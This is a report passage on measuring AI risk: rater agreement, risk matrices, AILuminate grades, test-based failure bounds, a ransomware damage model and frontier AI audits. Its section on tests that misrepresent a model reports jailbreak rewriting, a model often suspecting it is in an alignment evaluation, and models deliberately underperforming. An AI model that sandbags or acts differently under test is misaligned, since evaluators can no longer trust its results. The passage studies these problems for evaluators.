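Raw agreement, such as 18 cases out of 30, is hard to interpret because people who guess will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two teams each classify the same 100 AI systems, and each marks 20 of them as high-risk.

| | Team B: high-risk | Team B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Team A: not high-risk | 10 | 70 | 80 |
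| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The teams agree on 80 systems. If each had picked its 20 at random, they would have agreed on about 68, because (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) uses a convention in which 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial". These labels can overstate agreement. Of the 30 systems that at least one team marked as high-risk, only 10 were marked by both. If the high-risk label carried legal duties, whether the other 20 systems faced them would depend on which team did the assessment.

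Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. When nearly every item gets the same label, chance agreement is so high that a few differences lower kappa sharply, so *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* recommends also reporting the percentage agreement. On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa counts small differences as partial agreement. The two assessors in the study by Huang and colleagues had an unweighted kappa of 0.41 and a weighted kappa of 0.73, using weights that penalise large gaps most.

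### How well people agree on AI risks

Few studies have measured agreement between people rating the same AI risk. *Farsight* (2024) provides the most direct evidence on likelihood and severity, the two axes of a risk matrix. In the study, 42 Google employees listed possible harms from four AI features, including an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven people with responsible AI experience then rated the 989 harms on four-point scales, with three raters for each harm. The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, little better than chance.

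These raters worked from short descriptions, used scales with no numerical bands, and weren't specialists in fields such as education. A better-prepared team might agree more, but an organisation that fills in a matrix in a single meeting may be no better prepared than they were.

People agree more on narrower questions about what has already happened. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether reported incidents matched a defined question. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their kappa was 0.88 on whether a response included an investigation and 0.70 on whether it included access management (control over who can use a system).

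The evidence on legal risk classes is less direct. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two of the authors classified 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices under the EU's AI Act, and their answers matched a language model's for 85% of the uses. The model rated 58% of the uses as high-risk and nearly all the rest as low-risk. If the two authors rated similar shares as high-risk and low-risk, chance would give about 51% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.70. But this measures agreement between people and a model, not among people. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) had four people work separately and reports a kappa of 0.69, using a version of the measure for more than two raters, but they were sorting 87 of the Act's requirements, not AI systems.

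Classifying real systems is probably harder. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of one large company as they used an online questionnaire to find the legal risk class of an AI system. The employees assessed different systems, so the study couldn't measure agreement, but it showed where people might disagree. When answering questions about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended purpose. Others struggled to decide whether their system was a "safety component", a term that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently.

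Specialists can also struggle with classification. In appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, researchers could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 German AI start-ups (11%). More examples should help, since employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues consulted definitions and examples more than any other aid. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems list examples from several sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026).

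Assessors can agree closely on individual ratings and still reach different overall results. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a method that turns ratings of an AI agent's capabilities into an overall maturity level. When two panels worked from different evidence about the same 22 code repositories, their ratings agreed closely, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the overall levels matched for only 11 repositories, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. Huang and colleagues' rules could magnify small differences in the same way. One of their two assessors scored a project's query limits 1 and the other scored them 0. If a core defence depends on those limits, the 0 alone gives the attack the maximum rating.

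Some disagreement between raters comes from their values, and clearer instructions won't remove it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The experts disagreed about what AI should do in that setting, and someone would have to settle that question before their ratings could match.

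*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that raters can agree perfectly because they all have the same bias. If every recruiter in the employer's sample distrusts career gaps, they will agree about which applicants are unqualified, and the test will miss the discrimination it was meant to find.

A better check is to compare judgements with events. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking based on reported incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement between the rankings could be due to chance. The comparison covered only 17 risks, too few to show that the experts were wrong.

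### When a rough score is enough

Matrices take little time or money to use. A team can rate forty risks in an afternoon, and people have to explain their assumptions when they disagree about which cell a risk belongs in. Matrices also get the obvious cases right, because any sensible choice of bands ranks a frequent, severe harm above a rare, trivial one. The risk consultant Talbot (2018) argues that independent teams will probably reach similar rankings if they define the risks and the bands precisely. The better agreement on narrowly defined questions fits his argument. Even Cox advises using matrices with caution, and carefully explaining the judgements built into them, rather than rejecting them outright.

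A matrix is therefore good enough for deciding what to examine first. The employer could rate its forty risks, set aside those that every rater puts in the lowest bands on both axes, and study the rest. It should keep any potentially severe harm on the list, however unlikely, because matrices work badly for rare catastrophes. The raters should score separately before they discuss the risks. If two of their scores are more than one band apart, the raters probably know different facts or care about different things, and the employer should find out which.

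A rough score is also enough when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as fixing minor faults in the wrong order. It is not enough for dividing a safety budget, comparing companies that chose their own bands, or deciding whether a risk is within a numerical tolerance, such as the employer's two-point limit for the hiring tool.

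## From test results to an estimate of harm

To decide whether a frontier model is within a numerical tolerance, a developer needs an estimate of the harm it will cause. No test measures this harm directly. A test can show that a model solves hacking puzzles, but someone then has to work out how much damage criminals would do with that ability.

### The links between a score and a harm

One risk is that criminals use a model to extort money from companies. A high score on a hacking test matters for this risk only if the same ability helps criminals attack live networks, and they may first have to get round the model's safeguards. The harm then depends on how many criminals try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victim.

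| Link | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in a test | Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common way of scoring) | Test tasks differ from real ones |
| Help to a real attacker | Trials of people with and without AI; expert estimates | Trials are expensive and cover only existing models |
| Number of attackers and attempts | Police records; reports from security firms | Criminals hide, and few failed attempts become public |
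| Success of an attempt | Past attacks; expert estimates for each step | Successes are easier to observe than failures |
| Damage | Surveys of victims; records of ransom payments | Some victims stay silent, and a few huge losses distort the average |

The first link has the most evidence. By December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most capable systems and found AI rivalling or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the institute could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested. Its testers needed several hours to find a general way round a newer model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an older model. A determined criminal could therefore probably get whatever help a model could give.

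The weakest parts of the estimate are how much difference that help makes and how many people will use it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by SaferAI, that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in real-world risk, so they had to ask experts. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack succeeds, partly because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't exceed 1.

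Records of real attacks can narrow the gap between test results and an estimate of harm. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI. They looked for the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for each. This shows where AI would help attackers most, but not how many more attacks will follow.

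### How AILuminate sets its grades

Even the first link requires judgement, as the AILuminate benchmark shows. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, built it to grade how well chatbots resist requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. Version 1.0 has 1,000 official prompts for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, privacy and suicide (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that break the benchmark's rules.

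Four of the five grades depend on how that score compares with a reference system's. The right-hand column shows the limits if the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its replies (an invented figure).

| Grade | Rule | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Above 0.1% and up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 1% and 3% |
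| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters (small by current standards). At least two such models therefore always earn a "Good" or better. If small models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, a chatbot that stays at 2% drops from "Good" to "Fair".

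This encourages progress and makes products easy to compare, but the grades aren't based on a decision about how much harm is acceptable. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 2% of its replies to such requests could still earn a "Good", though it would break them 20,000 times if it received a million of these requests.

A panel of language models judges the replies, because people could not read them all. Its designers tried above all to avoid missing harmful replies, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the resulting error can span several grades, though the panel judges the reference system just as harshly, which cancels out part of the error. The rules also allow a reply on medical, legal, financial or electoral questions to pass if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct.

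### What a clean result proves

Suppose a chatbot breaks no rules in any of the 1,000 prompts on one hazard. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because 1,000 prompts can easily miss a rare failure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which is why the safeguard tests described earlier needed 30, 300 and 3,000 failed attacks in a row.

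For 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3%, so a perfect score on one hazard can't show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets the 0.1% limit for "Excellent" on that hazard. A perfect score on all 12,000 prompts can show that it meets the limit for the overall grade, because the bound is then 3/12,000 = 0.025%.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. In *n* trials, a single failure raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, since a million dangerous requests a day would lead to 100 harmful replies.

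The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. AILuminate lets its suppliers write some prompts as variations on others, provided they don't amount to the same prompt. If a tester made 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 ideas, and the chatbot treated every version of an idea alike, the test would amount to only 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1% instead of 0.01%.

A bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty thousand clean replies to single questions in English show little about long conversations, or about an attacker who keeps changing the question until the model fails.

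### Comparing people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps is a randomised trial. Researchers give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same dangerous task (or a harmless substitute), and compare the results.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) was an early trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about how to create a biological threat, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the result doesn't show that current models would make as little difference.

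Trials of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose 5 of 50 people (10%) complete a task without AI and 10 of 50 (20%) complete it with AI. The model appears to double the success rate. But the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points, so the result is consistent both with the model giving no help and with it more than tripling the success rate. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points.

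Murray and colleagues list further limits. Trials are costly, nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers, and the results apply only to models that already exist. The volunteers may also differ from real attackers, who have stronger motives and more time.

Even after a perfect trial, researchers must still estimate the later steps that lead to harm. Halstead and Righetti, in work that Murray and colleagues cite, started from hypothetical trial results, such as AI adding ten percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimated how much this would raise the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. That estimate depends on how many people with such skills want to cause an epidemic, which no trial of volunteers can measure.

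### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray and colleagues went through the whole chain for cybercrime, in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by states, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. They divided each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They then split the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
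3. They estimated every factor for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. They picked two benchmarks as risk indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind set in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task.
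6. They had a computer draw values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiply them, which gives a range for the total damage. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

In the scenario they document most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in the companies' software. The groups steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. The table gives the baseline.

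| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Separate ranges for each stage |
| Ransom per success, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |

The ransom and recovery costs add up to about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

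A reader can trace where each figure came from. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal teams that rent ransomware from larger gangs and assumed that 200 of them are groups of about ten people. They estimated that 40% of these groups attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80, and that 40% of those 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32. Because 29% of ransomware attacks start with a software flaw, they took 29% of the 32, which is about 9, and rounded it to 10.

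They also checked the result against an outside figure. The baseline implies about $20 million a year in ransoms for these groups. If every ransomware criminal earned a similar amount, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. One firm recorded $813 million in payments in 2024. Such a check could expose a tenfold error, though probably not a twofold one.

### What the experts estimated

For the AI-assisted version of this scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They made their first estimates alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, and then estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other's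 arguments before they give a final estimate.

The work was demanding because each expert had to make about 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks on ten factors. One expert estimated that AI help would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. Experts should usually have given wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average. Some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average.

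For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, such as malware analyst. One human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model with human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

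The simulated experts estimated the ransomware damage with the AI of October 2025 at between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. That range covers the middle 90% of the simulated outcomes, and its top is about 200 times its bottom. The most likely value was $103 million. The small difference between this and the baseline's $102 million doesn't measure what AI adds, because the first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. With AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks, the range rose to between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

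Average damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateur email fraud. Average damage was below the baseline in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some extreme outcomes and lowered the average. The method may therefore explain part of the decrease.

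Other simplifications bias the estimates in both directions. The model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, which raises the estimated damage. It also leaves out new kinds of attack and may underestimate rare, enormous losses. Lacking a better indicator, Murray and colleagues used a benchmark of hacking puzzles as the indicator for the outcome of ransom negotiations. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using the estimates to set priorities, for example to show defenders which stages of an attack AI helps most.

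### How uncertainties combine

Multiplying uncertain numbers produces a more uncertain one, and how much more depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If all three err in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3).

If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel. If each of the three factors follows a lognormal distribution and is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, their spreads on a log scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√3 ≈ 6.7 either way.

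The difference can affect a decision. In the earlier example, criminals make 50 attempts a year, the model makes 2% of them succeed, and the safeguards let 5% of those through. This gives 0.05 extra successful attacks a year, which is above the tolerance of 0.01. Suppose that, for each of the three figures, there is a 95% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate.

| | Independent errors | Errors all in the same direction |
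|---|---|---|
| Range for attacks per year | 0.0075–0.34 | 0.002–1.4 |
| Chance that the risk is within the tolerance | About 5% | About 17% |

The developer should hold the model back in both cases, but in the second it has much less reason to be confident, and the worst plausible outcome is four times as bad.

Errors are often related in practice. An expert who overrates AI will probably overestimate both the number of attackers and their success, and a tool that makes attacks easier may also attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues therefore drew all the factors in each simulated outcome from the same expert, so that an optimist's low estimates were combined with each other. This accounts for the experts' individual biases but not for a mistake that all nine share.

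### Broader coverage with less detail

Assessing nine cybercrime scenarios took a large team and weeks or months of experts' time, and the scenarios don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept rougher estimates to cover more dangers. They adapt the method that nuclear engineers use to trace sequences of failures, and argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

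Their assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what could go wrong if that one feature were as strong as it could plausibly be, and write out the steps that could lead to harm. They consider harms from failure, such as a wrong diagnosis, and from success, such as a working cyberattack.

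They then place the harm at one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. To estimate its likelihood, they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each given that the previous one has happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, a 10% chance that, if it can, someone uses it to do so within a year, and a 4% chance that the attempt then causes a major blackout. The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

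The assessors record that figure as one of nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports. A table then converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. This final step has some of the weaknesses of any risk matrix, although the likelihood bands are at least defined numerically.

When assessors in a team disagree widely, they compare their assumptions and estimate again. The team then keeps the highest estimate that someone can justify, to avoid underestimating the danger. But a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system, because it is more likely to include a pessimist. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so a system with one severe scenario can look the same as a system with fifty. Readers can see the difference in a separate table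 of all the scenarios.

Reviewers of the method liked its systematic search for dangers but asked for exercises to help assessors practise estimating. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the method, their software was an early version in its first user tests. They did not report whether separate teams using the method reach similar results.

### When a test misrepresents the model

All these methods depend on test results that reflect how a model will behave in use. Results may not reflect this if testers don't try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot in which the company PRISM Eval automatically rewrote prompts to get round a model's safeguards. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. AILuminate's fixed prompts imitate ordinary users and people who know a few simple tricks, so its scores are weak evidence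 of what a persistent expert could achieve.

A model can also do well because it saw the test during training. To prevent this, MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret, bars its suppliers from selling the same prompts to others and holds some in reserve. If a chatbot does much worse on fresh prompts, it has probably learned the old ones. But the public can read only a tenth of a separate practice set, so most outsiders cannot check the quality of the official prompts.

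Test conditions may differ from real ones in other ways. Murray and colleagues found neither of their benchmarks ideal for judging how well AI helps an intruder spread through a company's network, because few of the tasks involve more than one server. In a pilot test of AI models that interpret images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models gave harmless answers only because they had misunderstood the question. A more capable version might understand the question and give a harmful answer.

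The newest problem is that models recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. The finding doesn't prove that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may not carry over to real use.

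This could greatly weaken the bound from the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 30,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them. If its behaviour when it suspects a test doesn't predict its behaviour otherwise, only the other 1,200 trials count, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3/1,200, or 1 in 400. Even those 1,200 trials may not be typical, and a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

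More trials of the same kind would not fix this. Testers could instead make the tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real use, and compare the model's behaviour when its output does and doesn't express suspicion. They should also measure how often such suspicion appears in real use. If it appears in most real use too, the test conditions are less unusual than the 96% suggests.

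Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when the test measures how much it could help criminals, because the criminal supplies the bad intention and the model needs only the skill. Recognition still matters if the model hides that skill. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the institute's 2025 research found models could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when prompted to. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because it is easier for a model to hide a skill than to fake one.

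### False precision and hidden guesses

The tables in the ransomware study give some support to the sceptic's claim that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. They list the most likely recovery cost with AI help as $703,448.7619, to a hundredth of a cent, although the range runs from about $280,000 to $1.8 million. An executive who wants to launch a product could quote only the first figure.

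In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues reply that verbal estimates are harder to check than numerical ones. Almost any outcome would fit a company's prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If the company instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, its estimate was wrong and it can look for the reason. A company that releases a model without stating a figure has still judged the risk acceptable, but nobody else can check that judgement for mistakes.

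Because the ransomware study gives numbers instead of just calling attacks "frequent", readers can check its reasoning and find an inconsistency. Murray and colleagues calculated the number of attempts per group in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. At 6.4%, they rise to about 550 and 625, both above the model's upper limit of 500. The true number of attempts may therefore be well above 200, which would raise the estimated damage.

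This is a strong argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for using them to approve a release. An estimate with a 200-fold range can support a decision only if the whole range falls on one side of the tolerance. The exact figure would hardly matter if the tolerance for this kind of ransomware were $5 billion a year, but if it were $100 million, the simulation could not show whether the risk was within it. A company that quoted the most likely value in that case would be choosing the answer it preferred.

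The company should therefore state the range and assumptions behind its estimate, and round it to the one or two digits that the evidence supports. It should also publish the estimate before the release and set a date for comparing it with actual events. For ransomware, a year of police and insurance records could show whether the number of such groups was closer to 10 or 40. For loss of control, there may be no events to compare, and an error in the estimate could go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

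## Who audits, with what access and against which criteria

A developer that publishes an estimate of harm has usually also chosen the method, run the tests and written the summary. In an audit, people who did not do that work check it against stated criteria and report their findings in writing. The value of those findings depends on what the auditors could see and whether they could report bad news without hurting their own interests.

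### Three kinds of check

Take the developer in the cyberattack example, whose safeguards have to stop 99% of attacks. Suppose its company safety framework also tells staff to retest the safeguards after every change to the model's filters, and to hold back a release until they pass. (The details are invented.)

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who report to the board rather than the product team. They choose an area where a failure would matter, collect the records, test a sample and report what they find. Here they might pull 40 filter changes from the engineering logs and look for a dated retest after each one. If four have none, they can report that staff skipped the retest in 10% of the sample, and that the rate across all changes is probably between 3% and 24%. The board can learn from this whether a control operates, but not how dangerous the model is.

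In an outside evaluation, an independent group tests the model. The group agrees with the developer on a question and the access it needs, tries to draw out everything the model can do, and compares the results with a threshold. It needs access to the model, preferably including a version without safeguards, and enough time for testing. If 300 attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the group can report with 95% confidence that the safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts like its own. The group can't determine whether staff followed the company's procedures, because it doesn't observe their work.

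To audit a company against its own framework, the auditor turns each promise in the published text into a yes-or-no question, asks for the evidence and marks the promise as kept, broken or impossible to judge. Most of the evidence is internal, such as dated minutes, approvals and unredacted test reports. If the company promised that its safeguards would pass testing before release, but it released the model on 3 June and the safeguards passed on 10 June, it broke the promise even if the model turned out to be safe. If the company kept every promise, the auditor still can't conclude that the framework was strict enough. Wording such as "may consider" will also make many promises impossible to judge.

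AI companies have mostly bought outside evaluations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists tests of particular capabilities and information security certificates, but finds little evidence that anyone checks companies' governance or compliance with their risk frameworks. A company may therefore be right to say that independent experts have assessed its model, but that doesn't show whether the company did what it promised.

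### Designing an internal audit

Gomez and colleagues adapt an established method of internal auditing. A chief audit executive first studies how the organisation works, then identifies and ranks its risks, and lists everything that could be audited. The executive uses that list to draw up a plan for the coming months, which the board approves. This makes it harder for the managers under review to keep an awkward subject off the list.

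The audit plan has to divide effort among three levels. A model-level audit checks whether dangerous-capability tests reflect real behaviour and whether filters withstand attack. A system-level audit covers the safeguards around the model, such as protection of the weights, logging and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who can approve, delay or overrule a release. Model-level audits examine the danger most directly, but Gomez and colleagues rate them worst on cost, disruption to releases and how quickly the findings go out of date. A new jailbreak can invalidate a finding about filters within days, whereas one about the board's powers may hold for a year.

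Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They cite an estimate that a major model came out about every 110 days, so a yearly cycle would span three releases, and the company might have withdrawn the audited model by the time the auditors reported. In the example, the developer could check its filter changes continuously with software and review its release committee once a year.

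Auditors also need information at different levels of detail. An organisation chart shows that the chief risk officer can stop a model's release. Procedures show how the officer should do so, and interviews and incident records may show that the officer tried once and was overruled. Only technical logs would show that staff had already been using the model for a month. Each additional level of access makes the findings more reliable but increases the number of people who could leak valuable information. Options for limiting that risk include letting auditors read sensitive material only in a secure room or only for a limited time.

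Gomez and colleagues favour an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists. Employees can handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists add skills and some independence. The proposal has not yet been implemented. It builds on an earlier analysis by Schuett but doesn't solve a problem he raised, which is how to secure genuine independence in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. An internal auditor can bypass the chief executive and report to the board, but that helps little if the board habitually defers to the chief executive.

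### How deeply an outsider can look

An outside auditor is freer to criticise but usually has less information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can establish. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly reach conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and want it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and take a wider view of its risks.

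At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Even a very good audit today therefore depends on some honesty from the company, and the AAL labels would at least make that dependence visible. Without them, a company can describe both a two-week test through a public interface and a three-month investigation as an "independent assessment" in a press release.

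The proposal covers the whole company because a model that is never sold can still cause harm if it is stolen or misbehaves during internal use. Auditors would therefore examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. They would also attach conditions to each finding, so that a conclusion about the example's safeguards would lapse as soon as the developer changed the filters.

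Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Such organisations would gain from a rule that every developer needs an auditor. The argument may still be sound, but this interest means the part on who would check the auditors deserves close scrutiny.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much difference access makes. One, published in May, was largely a check of the written argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, which a reader who saw only the verdict would not have learned. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small,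 with questions too coarse to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A later assessment went much further. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

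In October, while this was going on, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR's access looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1. But METR was answering a narrow question about the speed of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would look at the company's risks more broadly. METR also relied on Anthropic for nearly everything it knew about that question.

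### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

METR took Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline. It concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, the company's models were probably now getting better about twice as fast. A true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the baseline would not have surprised METR.

The measurement behind this used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A combined index also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too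 low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The benchmarks alone can't show that progress had doubled. Most of the METR team thought it had, partly because of other evidence, but some disagreed.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times that pace. AI would have added only 0.24 times the old pace if the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 times if it were 3 times the old one. Because both the share and the pace are uncertain, the estimate of AI's own effect is less certain than either. METR was more confident in ruling out one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest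 factor.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff reported a far larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if accurate, the figure would be compatible with a doubling of the overall research pace. If half the time in a research project goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs, making the staff work 12 times faster cuts the total to 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so the project goes about 1.8 times faster.

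### What the August report understated

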